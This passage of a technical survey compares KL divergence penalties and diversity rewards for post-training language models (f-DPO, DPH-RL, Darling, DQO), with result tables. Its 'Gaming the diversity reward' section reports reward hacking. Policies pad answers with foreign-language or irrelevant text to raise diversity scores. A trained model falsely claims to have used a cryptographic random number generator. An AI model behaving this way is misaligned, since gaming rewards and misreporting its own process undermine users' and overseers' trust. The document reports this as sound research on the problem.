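Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. Suppose the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training cuts B to 0.001 while A and C keep their 6:1 ratio. Reverse KL is then 0.35, and it would reach only 0.36 if B's probability fell to zero. Forward KL is 1.46 and grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero. People therefore describe forward KL as mass-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of a distribution.

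Whether forward KL prevents collapse depends partly on its role in the objective, although these labels suggest that it should. A divergence that penalizes departure from the reference model helps determine which policy is best, whereas one that measures fit to a target distribution chosen in advance affects only how training approaches that target.

### f-DPO

Both directions of KL belong to the family of f-divergences,

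D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) f( u(y) ), with u(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

where f is a convex function and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives forward KL. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, use the whole family as penalties in a generalization of DPO called f-DPO.

The derivation follows the one for DPO. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective, so r(x, y) − β f′(u(y)) must be the same for every response, where f′ is the slope of f. If λ(x) is that common value, then

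r(x, y) = β f′( u(y) ) + λ(x).

As in DPO, the term that is the same for both responses cancels, which leaves the loss

L = −log σ( β f′( u(y_c) ) − β f′( u(y_r) ) ).

For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1, and the result is ordinary DPO.

The argument works only if every response has nonzero probability under the optimal policy. If a response has zero probability, its reward could be anything below a certain level, so it cannot be recovered from the policy. Wang and colleagues therefore require f′ to be invertible and undefined at u = 0. The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², fails because its slope at zero is finite (−2). Total variation fails because its slope takes only two values and so cannot be inverted. Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence qualify, as do the α-divergences with α between 0 and 1, which run from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

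The choice of f affects how much the probability of a bad response must fall. Suppose one response has a reward 10β below another's, and the better response keeps its reference probability. The "share kept" column below gives the fraction of its reference probability that the worse response keeps. The last three columns give results from Wang and colleagues, who trained the open model Pythia-2.8B on the HH-RLHF preference data and sampled 25 responses per test prompt.

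| Divergence | f′(u) | Share kept | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | 0.00005 | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log( 2u / (1 + u) ) | 0.00002 | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | (1 − u^−α) / α | 0.010 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | (1 − u^−α) / α | 0.028 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | (1 − u^−α) / α | 0.051 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
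| Forward KL | −1/u | 0.091 | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Diversity rises and accuracy falls as the divergence gets closer to forward KL. Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves almost exactly like reverse KL here, as expected from the "share kept" column, although it is often described as a compromise between the two KL directions.

Accuracy is presumably the share of test pairs in which the policy's implied reward is higher for the chosen response, so guessing would score 50%. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests a test of only 256 pairs and a margin of error of about six points. If so, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon differ by one pair, and forward KL is not clearly better than guessing. Some of forward KL's extra diversity may come from learning little from the preference labels. A fairer comparison would be with a reverse KL model that has a larger β and equally low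 accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tried these divergences with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO builds on. Subtracting forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence from the reward made training unstable, because these penalties vary over a much wider range than reverse KL.

### The optimum under forward KL

For forward KL, the equation for the reward becomes r = Λ − β π_ref / π, writing Λ for λ(x). Solving for the policy gives

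π(y | x) = β π_ref(y | x) / ( Λ − r(x, y) ).

Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. It has no simple formula in general, but a program can find it by trial and error. In the three-answer example, where A and B earn 1 and C earns 0.9, Λ is about 1.095 at β = 0.1.

| β | A | B | C | C under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.606 | 0.303 | 0.092 | 0.091 |
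| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.316 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 0.01 | 0.661 | 0.330 | 0.009 | 0.000005 |

Forward and reverse KL give similar probabilities at β = 1 and very different ones at β = 0.01. When β is small, an answer whose reward is Δ below the best gets a probability of about β π_ref / Δ under forward KL, so halving β roughly halves that probability. Under reverse KL, the probability shrinks exponentially in 1/β.

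This helps C, which is nearly as good as the others, but forward KL also preserves bad answers. If C's reward were 0 instead of 0.9, its probability at β = 0.1 would still be 0.009 under forward KL, compared with 0.000005 under reverse KL.

A and B stay at 2:1 throughout, as they do under every divergence in the f-DPO table, because equal rewards imply equal values of f′(u) and so equal ratios to the reference. If people like A and B equally, no version of f-DPO can make B as common as A at its optimum.

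GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that neither direction of KL guarantees coverage, and that β, the rewards and the reference probabilities matter more than the direction. In one of their simulations, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the better answer was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference. The reverse KL formula predicts that the policy will switch from favoring the lower-reward answer to favoring the better one as β falls below 0.132, and the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Either direction of KL could produce one peak or two, depending on β.

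They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the model had favoured before training. But many runs with their own method, MARA, which changes the target distribution, gave both numbers about equally often.

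The collapse went further than the formulas predict. The optimum preserves the reference ratio, so the model should still have produced some 2s. Chance probably contributed, because the reward does nothing to restore a lost balance when every sampled answer is correct, and the KL penalty was weak in most of these runs (β between 0.001 and 0.03). The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty can fail to preserve variety, but weaker evidence that a narrow optimum was the cause.

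### Fitting a chosen target

Maximizing reward with a reverse KL penalty is equivalent to fitting π_β by reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that adding a forward KL penalty to a reward does not, in general, give the same gradient as fitting any fixed target by forward KL. Forward KL is called mass-covering because of how it fits a target, so the term does not automatically apply to the penalty.

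Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, study the fit itself. Their method, f-DPG, starts with an explicit target distribution p. This could be π_β, or the reference model restricted to texts that contain a particular word. Training then minimizes D_f(π, p), whose gradient is

E[ f′( π(y) / p(y) ) ∇ log π(y) ], with y sampled from π.

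This has the form of an ordinary policy gradient with −f′(π/p) as the reward, except that this pseudo-reward changes as the policy changes. The table gives the pseudo-reward for a response that the policy produces 100 times too rarely or 100 times too often, relative to its value when π = p.

| Divergence | 100 times too rare | 100 times too common |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | +4.6 | −4.6 |
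| Jensen-Shannon | +3.9 | −0.68 |

Forward KL gives a very large pseudo-reward to a response that the policy makes much less likely than the target distribution does, but the policy rarely samples such a response, so the training signal is noisy. When Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 to include specific words, the forward KL version ended up further from the target than versions trained with other divergences, even when they measured the distance by forward KL. A larger batch reduced the noise, but forward KL still did worse.

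Reverse KL strongly penalizes responses that are more common under the policy than under the target distribution, and a policy can avoid that penalty by giving little probability to whole regions of the target. When Go and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment, the policy trained with reverse KL had the highest sentiment score but low entropy, and it failed to reduce the other three divergences they measured. Jensen-Shannon divergence balanced alignment and diversity well on every task, and they recommend it as a default.

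If the model can represent the target exactly, all these divergences have the same optimum, because each is zero only when π equals p. Go and colleagues tested this with a target model that had the same architecture as the policy. The policy trained with reverse KL lost entropy early in training but then recovered and covered the rest of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate the same point with a two-peaked target. A single bell curve fitted with reverse KL settles on one peak, while one fitted with forward KL spreads across both. A more flexible distribution matches both peaks with either divergence.

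The choice of divergence may still matter for large language models, even though they are very flexible. In the f-DPG experiments on sentiment, the ranking of the divergences stayed roughly the same as the model grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Even with a flexible model, training still has to find the optimum from a limited number of samples.

f-DPO and f-DPG both date from 2023, and their language models had at most 2.8 billion parameters. More recent tests mostly use larger models and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. In that setting, it matters a great deal whether the divergence is estimated from the policy's samples or from the reference model's.

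### Where the samples come from

Many GRPO programs estimate the KL penalty for a sampled response with the expression

log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + π_ref(y) / π(y) − 1.

The estimator π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π) equals reverse KL when averaged over the policy's samples. But Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that programs differentiate this expression directly, and its average gradient is that of forward KL. The gradient of the logarithm averages to zero. The rest of the gradient is −(π_ref/π) ∇ log π, which averages over samples from π to −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇ log π(y), the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π).

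Some training runs described as using reverse KL have therefore accidentally used something closer to forward KL. In small simulations, Tang and Munos found that this penalty led the policy to the forward KL optimum, β π_ref / (Λ − r), instead of the reverse KL optimum. The match is less exact for text, because training applies the penalty token by token to responses that the policy wrote. The penalty then reflects the forward KL between next-token distributions after the policy's own prefixes, and doesn't directly check how the reference model would continue from other prefixes.

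Sampling from the policy also makes a lost answer hard to detect. Suppose the reference model gives an answer 30% of the time and the policy gives it once in 10,000 attempts. The answer has a 0.16% chance of appearing in a group of 16 policy samples, and when it does appear, the ratio π_ref/π is 3,000. The estimate is correct on average but nearly always does not reflect the loss. A single sample from the reference model has a 30% chance of being that answer.

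### DPH-RL: rehearsing the reference model's correct answers

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), which samples from the reference model. Before training, the model answers each prompt eight times. A prompt counts as mastered if at least six answers are correct, or seven for the stronger Qwen models. For each mastered prompt, the program draws one more answer and stores it if it is correct. All other prompts go into an exploration set.

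The two sets have different losses. Exploration prompts use the usual reinforcement learning loss with no KL penalty, so the policy is free to move away from a reference that does badly on them. Mastered prompts have no reward term, only a divergence from the reference model. The total is

L = L_explore + η · E[ D_f(π, π_ref) ],

with the average taken over mastered prompts and η setting the strength of the penalty. For forward KL, the part that depends on the policy is −log π(y | x) for the stored answer y, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss. The model keeps practising correct answers that it gave before training, and Li, Zhou and colleagues call this rehearsal. Because the answers are stored in advance, the reference model does not have to run during training.

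DPH-RL never applies both a reward and a penalty to the same prompt, so the formula for the forward KL optimum doesn't describe it. It stores only correct answers from the reference model, so it doesn't preserve the bad ones. But the model can't learn several solutions to a problem from a single stored answer, so any variety has to come from the range of prompts.

Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries. Bird is the benchmark closest to the training data, while Spider uses different databases. The single-attempt figures come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

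| Model | Bird, single attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single attempt | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO without KL | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| With reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

On Bird, forward KL did no better than reverse KL, and every trained model had a lower pass@16 than the model before training. The benefit is clearer on Spider and clearer still on mathematics, which the SQL training did not include. Across six mathematics tests, with k between 8 and 64, average pass@k was 60.4% before SQL training. It fell to 52.4% after GRPO and 48.5% with reverse KL, but was 61.0% with forward KL and 60.2% with Jensen-Shannon divergence. In these experiments, DPH-RL's main benefit was preventing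 forgetting.

In separate runs trained on mathematics, the method helped on the task itself.

| Average pass@k on mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| GRPO | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| With reverse KL | 49.6% | 68.0% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 54.4% | 70.4% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 54.2% | 70.7% |

These comparisons do not isolate the direction of KL, because DPH-RL also separates the prompts and stores only correct answers. The α-divergences that Li, Zhou and colleagues tried within DPH-RL are a better test. On Spider, pass@16 was 80.1%, 82.5% and 83.6% at α = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and 85.7% with forward KL. On Bird, the same four settings gave 69.1%, 69.8%, 70.4% and 71.6%. Direction therefore seems to matter within DPH-RL, but only by a few points.

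More rehearsal can lower single-attempt accuracy. When the Jensen-Shannon version used all the training prompts for both exploration and rehearsal, its single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, slightly below that of GRPO, although its pass@16 was the highest of any trained model (76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider). Li, Zhou and colleagues recommend rehearsing only prompts that the model answered correctly all eight times, and keeping all eight answers. That version used 8% of the prompts for rehearsal and still beat GRPO on all six measures.

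### A result in favour of reverse KL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics. Their method, FRPO, is based on the observation that an early token affects the KL cost of every token after it. It subtracts the remaining cost from each token's advantage:

A_t = A − β Σ_{j ≥ t} log( π(y_j | x, y_{<j}) / π_ref(y_j | x, y_{<j}) ),

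where A is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole response. This is the reverse KL version, and Yao and colleagues derive a similar correction for forward KL. They compared the two directions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with and without subtracting a baseline, a rough average of the future KL cost. The table gives pass@16.

| Test | Forward, no baseline | Reverse, no baseline | Forward, baseline | Reverse, baseline |
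|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6% | 84.8% | 75.2% | 68.3% |
| AIME24 | 22.3% | 32.2% | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| AIME25 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 19.9% |
| AMC23 | 70.6% | 79.2% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1% | 58.6% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| MinervaMath | 46.4% | 48.0% | 46.9% | 47.8% |

Without the baseline, reverse KL beat forward KL on five of the six tests and averaged 52.4% against 47.8%. With the baseline, its lead shrank to about 1.5 points. Adding the baseline lowered reverse KL's score on MATH500 by 16.5 points, more than any difference between the two directions, so these results are moderate evidence at best for reverse KL's advantage. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

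Their other experiments compared the reverse KL version of FRPO with the ordinary GRPO penalty, whose gradient resembles that of forward KL, according to Tang and Munos. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the GRPO penalty matched or beat FRPO on four of the six tests, but on a 30-billion-parameter model, FRPO was better on all six. The two methods also differ in whether they count future penalties, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of KL direction alone.

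The results for DPH-RL and FRPO conflict less than they appear to, because forward KL reduces accuracy more when the reference model is often wrong. For example, on a prompt where the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, with β = 0.1, the forward KL optimum is wrong 0.9% of the time if the reference is right 90% of the time, but 8.9% of the time if the reference is right only 10% of the time. With the weaker reference, the reverse KL optimum would be wrong 0.04% of the time.

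Qwen3-1.7B-Base was a weak reference, with an average pass@16 of 36% before training, so the trained model could improve a lot by moving away from it. A forward KL penalty on every prompt keeps such a model close to its own mistakes. DPH-RL applies the penalty only on prompts the reference usually gets right, and only to its correct answers. This restriction probably explains why forward KL also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose pass@k rose even under plain GRPO.

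The other likely reason is the source of the samples. Yao and colleagues estimate forward KL from the policy's own responses, so their penalty rarely covers answers the policy has stopped giving. DPH-RL computes it on stored answers, whether or not the policy still produces them. Forward KL should therefore be most useful when a capable model trains on a narrow task and must keep its existing abilities. Reverse KL is the safer choice when the reference is weak and its answers can't be filtered. Repeating the comparison on Qwen3-1.7B-Base using stored reference answers, with and without the wrong ones, would show how much the filtering and the source of the samples each contribute.

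## Rewarding a response for differing from others to the same prompt

GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt, so a program can check which of them give the same answer and reduce the reward for repeats. Because this compares the policy's responses with each other rather than with the reference model, it can make two equally good answers equally common even when the reference model favors one. A KL penalty cannot do this at its optimum.

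### Darling

Li and colleagues call their version Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, or Darling. It has five steps for each training prompt.

1. Sample n responses from the policy (eight in their experiments).
2. Sort the responses into semantic classes with a trained classifier.
3. Compute each response's diversity, which is the share of the other n − 1 responses that belong to a different class.
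4. Multiply this share by the response's quality reward.
5. Update the policy with GRPO, using the product as the reward and leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

Li and colleagues illustrate the third step with four jokes about programming. Two play on the double meaning of "bug", so each differs from two of the three other jokes and has a diversity of 2/3. The other two each differ from all three other jokes and have a diversity of 1. The table adds invented quality scores, with the fourth joke scoring lowest.

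| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "bug" joke | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Second "bug" joke | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Third joke | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Fourth joke | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.13 | −0.30 |

Training on quality alone would reinforce both "bug" jokes. Under Darling, only the third joke has a positive advantage.

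Multiplying quality by diversity favors unusual answers only if quality scores are positive. With a quality score of −2, a common answer with a diversity of 0.2 would earn −0.4, while a unique answer with a diversity of 1 would earn −2.

### How the reward divides probability

This illustrative calculation, which is not from Li and colleagues, assumes a prompt with two classes of answer, with qualities of 1 and 0.8, a classifier that makes no mistakes, very large groups, and no KL penalty. If the better class has probability p, the average reward is 1 × (1 − p) for its answers and 0.8p for the weaker class's answers. Training stops shifting probability when these rewards are equal, at p = 1/1.8, or about 56%. The weaker class therefore ends up with about 44%, even if it started at 20%, whereas it would disappear if quality were the only reward.

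The same calculation shows a risk when a prompt has only one good answer. An alternative with a quality of 0.2 still ends up with 17% of the probability, because the good answer loses reward as it becomes more common. With ten equally good classes, each receives a reward of 0.9, so a new class gains probability only if its quality is above 0.9. Li and colleagues trained on randomly sampled WildChat prompts, many of which presumably have one best answer. The problem does not arise in mathematics when wrong answers get a reward of 0, because multiplying that reward by diversity still gives 0.

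Smaller groups shift the balance towards the better class. Subtracting the group's mean reward normally reduces noise without changing the average direction of training. But a response that differs from the others also raises their diversity rewards, and so raises the mean that GRPO subtracts. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO therefore penalizes each response in a group of n, on average, by 1/(n − 1) of the reward it brings to the others, a fraction that is larger in smaller groups. An update that maximized the group's mean reward would credit the response with all of that reward.

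In the two-class example, their formula gives a split of 57% to 43% for groups of eight and 61% to 39% for groups of four. In groups of two, both responses always have the same diversity, so they differ only in quality and the better class gets 100%. The mean reward is highest at an even split, though.

Their correction, Team-GRPO, gives response k the advantage

A_k = n × ( mean reward of the group − mean reward of the group without k ).

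This gives −0.53 for each "bug" joke, +0.80 for the third joke and +0.27 for the fourth. The fourth joke now gets a positive value despite its low quality, because its presence raises the diversity of each "bug" joke from 1/2 to 2/3.

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with a related reward, quality × (1 + 2D), where D is the average embedding distance from the rest of the group. With groups of eight, ordinary GRPO lowered distinct₁₀ on NoveltyBench from 4.33 to 3.51, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.55. The first response scored slightly higher under GRPO (9.07 against 8.70 out of 10). Darling's reward falls to zero when all responses are alike, whereas a duplicate here keeps its full quality reward, so the incentive to differ is weaker and the experiment does not test Darling itself. GRPO with groups of eight still reached 96% of the best achievable value in exact calculations for a small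 example of this kind of reward.

### Ablations

Li and colleagues tested each of their design choices on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last two columns are win rates, with length adjustment for AlpacaEval.

| Training reward | distinct₁₀ | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.28 | 31.9% | 7.1% |
| Quality (GRPO) | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% |
| Quality, no division by standard deviation | 2.28 | 52.6% | 68.1% |
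| Quality × 4-grams, no division | 3.59 | 53.8% | 71.9% |
| Quality + classes | 5.23 | 53.2% | 69.2% |
| Quality × classes, with division | 3.35 | 51.6% | 69.7% |
| Quality × classes, no division (Darling) | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% |

Multiplying the two rewards was only slightly better than adding them, and on Arena-Hard it was no better. Li and colleagues prefer multiplication mainly because adding requires putting both rewards on the same scale and choosing their weights.

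The 4-gram version replaces the classifier with the share of a response's 4-grams that appear in no other response. It matched Darling on quality but produced fewer distinct answers (3.59 against 5.49). Much of the difference it rewarded was therefore in wording.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation mattered as much as the choice of diversity measure, raising the score from 3.35 to 5.49. The division amplifies noise, and it may also reduce diversity when responses are already varied. If all eight responses belong to different classes, they are equally diverse and differ only in quality. The division then turns even small quality differences into a full-sized update, which pushes the policy towards its best answer.

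This change also complicates the comparison with GRPO, because the main GRPO baseline keeps the division. Without the division, GRPO's win rate on creative writing is 68.1%, close to Darling's 68.8%, and its AlpacaEval score is within three points of Darling's. The gain in diversity, from 2.28 to 5.49, is clearly due to the diversity reward, but much of the gain in quality is not. On Arena-Hard's harder mathematics and coding prompts, Darling scores 31.1% and GRPO 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

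### Mathematics

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a second classifier to detect whether two solutions use different strategies. The classifier was trained on labels from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and matched that model's labels on 89% of 200 test pairs. The quality reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They trained two base models on 10,000 problems without a KL penalty and tested them on four sets of competition problems.

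| Model | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, Darling | 26.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | 32.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, Darling | 36.1% | 70.2% |

Darling raised pass@128 by 7.62 points for the smaller model and 10.16 for the larger one. It raised pass@1 by 3.51 points for the smaller model. The paper reports a pass@1 gain of 1.90 points for the larger model, but the results in its appendix average to a gain of 3.90.

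Pass@128 rose most on HMMT, the hardest test, by 12 and 16 points. HMMT has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to about four and five more problems solved. The results on OlympiadBench are more reliable because it has 675 problems. Pass@128 rose there by 4.0 and 4.9 points, and pass@1 by 3.3 and 5.8.

Li and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to better exploration, which is plausible, but the reward also changes how much each problem contributes to training. Suppose seven of eight solutions to an easy problem are correct and use the same method, while the eighth is wrong and uses another. Each correct solution receives a reward of 1/7, so the update is a seventh of its usual size. A lone correct solution to a hard problem receives the full reward of 1 if its method is unique. Darling therefore shifts weight from easy problems to hard ones, which could raise both scores even if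 the policy never learned a second method for any problem. A GRPO run with the same weighting of problems would distinguish between the two explanations, but the ablations do not include one.

### Using the model's own probability

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) use a simpler measure of rarity that needs no classifier. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Ordinary GRPO improved the success rate for up to 16 attempts per problem, but with several hundred attempts the trained model did worse than the original. Among the proofs sampled during training, GRPO had almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct ones.

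Their unlikeliness reward ranks the G proofs in a group by probability under the current policy, with rank 0 for the most probable:

r_i = R_i × ( 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank_i) / G ).

R_i is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, so an invalid proof receives no reward, however unusual it is. In the groups of 32 proofs that He et al. use, the most probable proof receives 0.75 if it is valid, and the least probable receives 0.99 if it is valid. They skip groups in which every proof is valid or every proof fails, so their method never shifts probability toward rarer proofs of a theorem that the model always solves. Darling can still reward a rare approach when every proof in the group is valid.

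The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved in one pass through the data, with 32 attempts per theorem. An update step is one adjustment of the model on the same batch of proofs.

| Version | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two update steps per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one step | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two steps | 8,065 |

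The unlikeliness reward improved results at large numbers of attempts but slightly worsened them at one or two. Extra update steps without this reward achieved nearly as much. GRPO stops reinforcing a response once its probability has risen by a set proportion, and common proofs tend to reach that limit first, so the later steps reinforce the rare ones. But each extra step adds about 70 seconds to a batch that takes about 190, whereas the ranking used for the unlikeliness reward adds almost no time.

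All the improved versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong as the GRPO baseline's. In a separate run, the stronger penalty alone prevented the decline at large numbers of attempts but improved little on the original model, so it does not explain the whole gain.

Low probability is a cruder signal of difference for ordinary text, as it is in DivPO. Li and colleagues found that the unlikeliness reward produced 3.53 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.49 for Darling.

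### Gaming the diversity reward

A policy can earn a diversity reward without giving a different answer. When Li and colleagues used the 4-gram reward in mathematics, Qwen3-4B often added text in another language or comments on how hard the problem was. In one example, the model gave its final answer and then continued under headings such as "What I Learned".

These additions increase the reward because its quality component depends only on the final answer. If half of a solution's 400 4-grams are unique, adding 200 more unique ones raises the share from 50% to 67%, which increases the reward by a third. Pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below the 23.4% of ordinary GRPO.

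*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports the same behaviour on GSM8K with a reward for the variety of a whole group of responses. The model answered correctly and then added random text. Multiplying the diversity term by the response's similarity to the prompt did not help because the model switched to irrelevant text that superficially resembled the prompt. The problem did not appear when a reward model scored the entire response.

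It is less clear whether policies also game trained classifiers. Li and colleagues do not report it for Darling, but some of their examples suggest that it may happen. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct picked 53 in all four answers to a request for a number between 1 and 100. After training with Darling, its answers were more varied (53, 73, 67 and 53), but it now explained each number, and in three of the four answers it claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which it did not have. When a user asked for one wallet shop and no reasoning, the trained model recommended Bellroy twice in four answers, each time with several sentences of justification.

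Li and colleagues regard responses that repeat the same number or shop as meaningfully distinct because their explanations differ. A user who wanted only a number or a shop would disagree. The classifier is wrong on about 22% of test pairs, and it may separate two identical answers just because their explanations differ. Comparing only the numbers or shop names in a large sample would show how often this happens.

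An independent test gave a much smaller gain. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, trained Qwen3-8B with Darling and with DGRPO, which uses embedding distance instead of a classifier. They sampled 64 answers to each of NoveltyBench's 100 curated prompts and had another language model rate their quality out of 100.

| Model | Semantic classes in 64 answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
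| Before training | 18.1 | 90.5 |
| Darling | 20.5 | 93.6 |
| DGRPO | 37.1 | 87.5 |
| Creative priming | 39.5 | 88.2 |

Darling's increase of 2.4 classes is within the margin of error, which is about 3.4 classes for each model. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, while DGRPO's were terse. One DGRPO answer gave a time traveller's first impression in a single line about neon and advertisements. Either style could earn the reward without new ideas, although DGRPO's score on the separate NoveltyBench classifier suggests that much of its variety was real.

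The weak result for Darling may also come from the setup. Albalak and colleagues multiplied diversity by the raw reward-model score. For DGRPO, they converted that score to a value between 0 and 1 with a midpoint at −5, which suggests that many raw scores were negative. Multiplying a negative score by diversity gives an unusual answer a lower reward than a common answer with the same score.

Creative priming leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short hint for each prompt. It rewards a hint when the resulting answers are good and varied. Every answer needs its own hint, so generating answers takes more computation.

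Other recent methods aim to make the diversity reward harder to game. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the reward only to responses above a quality threshold set for each prompt, and bases it on the distance to the nearest other response in the group. It also penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting, which are similar to the exploits Li and colleagues saw. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* rewards differences in genre, style and tone, and uses lexical and semantic measures only for evaluation.

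*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) points out that on hard reasoning problems, a different response is much easier to produce than a correct one, so a policy may earn the diversity reward without learning to solve the problem. The method therefore reduces the weight of that reward as training proceeds. This encourages exploration early on but removes the incentive to stay varied towards the end, which is a drawback if the finished model is supposed to give varied answers.

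## Scoring a whole set of responses at once

Darling compares each response with its group but still gives every response its own reward. Another approach scores the group as a whole, as a user might judge a list of four gift ideas. A list that repeats one excellent idea four times is worth little more than the idea alone, but adding up separate scores would rank it highest.

Scoring responses as a set can change which policy is optimal. With a fixed score for each response, a policy that always gives the best one is optimal. Suppose instead that a pair of responses earns 1 if it contains both A and B, and 0 otherwise. A policy that gives A with probability p and B the rest of the time earns 2p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, call training on such scores set reinforcement learning.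 Their definition excludes any set score whose expected value a fixed score for single responses could match for every policy. It therefore excludes a group's mean reward, whose expected value equals the expected reward of one response.

### The determinant as a volume

Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), the method in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, scores a group of k responses by the volume their embeddings span. It scales each embedding vector to length 1 and puts the similarity of every pair in a k × k matrix L. The determinant of L is the squared volume of the slanted box that has the vectors as its edges. This volume is largest when the vectors are all at right angles to each other and zero when any two are identical.

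For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 0.75 at s = 0.5, 0.19 at s = 0.9, and 0 for duplicates. The table compares the determinant with average pairwise distance (one minus similarity) for groups of four.

| Four responses | Average distance | det L | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.67 | 0 | 2.20 |
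| All different, every similarity 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 2.57 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 1 | 2.77 |

Average distance ranks the two pairs above four answers that really differ. The determinant does not, but it is zero for both the two pairs and four identical answers, so its logarithm, which DQO uses in training, is minus infinity for both. DQO therefore adds the identity matrix I before taking the determinant, which keeps the score finite and puts the four groups in a sensible order.

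*ProteinZero* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses an average-similarity penalty to train a model that proposes protein sequences. Such a penalty depends only on the length of the sum of the vectors. If half the vectors point one way and half point the opposite way, the sum is zero and the penalty is at its minimum, so it would not discourage collapse to two opposed types of output. *ProteinZero* still reports more varied sequences than its baselines, so this weakness need not appear in practice.

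The DQO paper tests the difference by training models to recommend a city, then sampling 100 answers from each.

| Training | Recommendations | Chance that two answers name the same city |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 94% |
| DQO with average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, two others 15 | 38% |
| DQO with determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, eight others 14 | 29% |

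The determinant produced 11 cities instead of four, but most of the improvement over GRPO came from having any diversity term at all.

### Combining volume with reward

DQO maximizes the expected value of

Σ_i r(x, y_i) + α log det(L + I),

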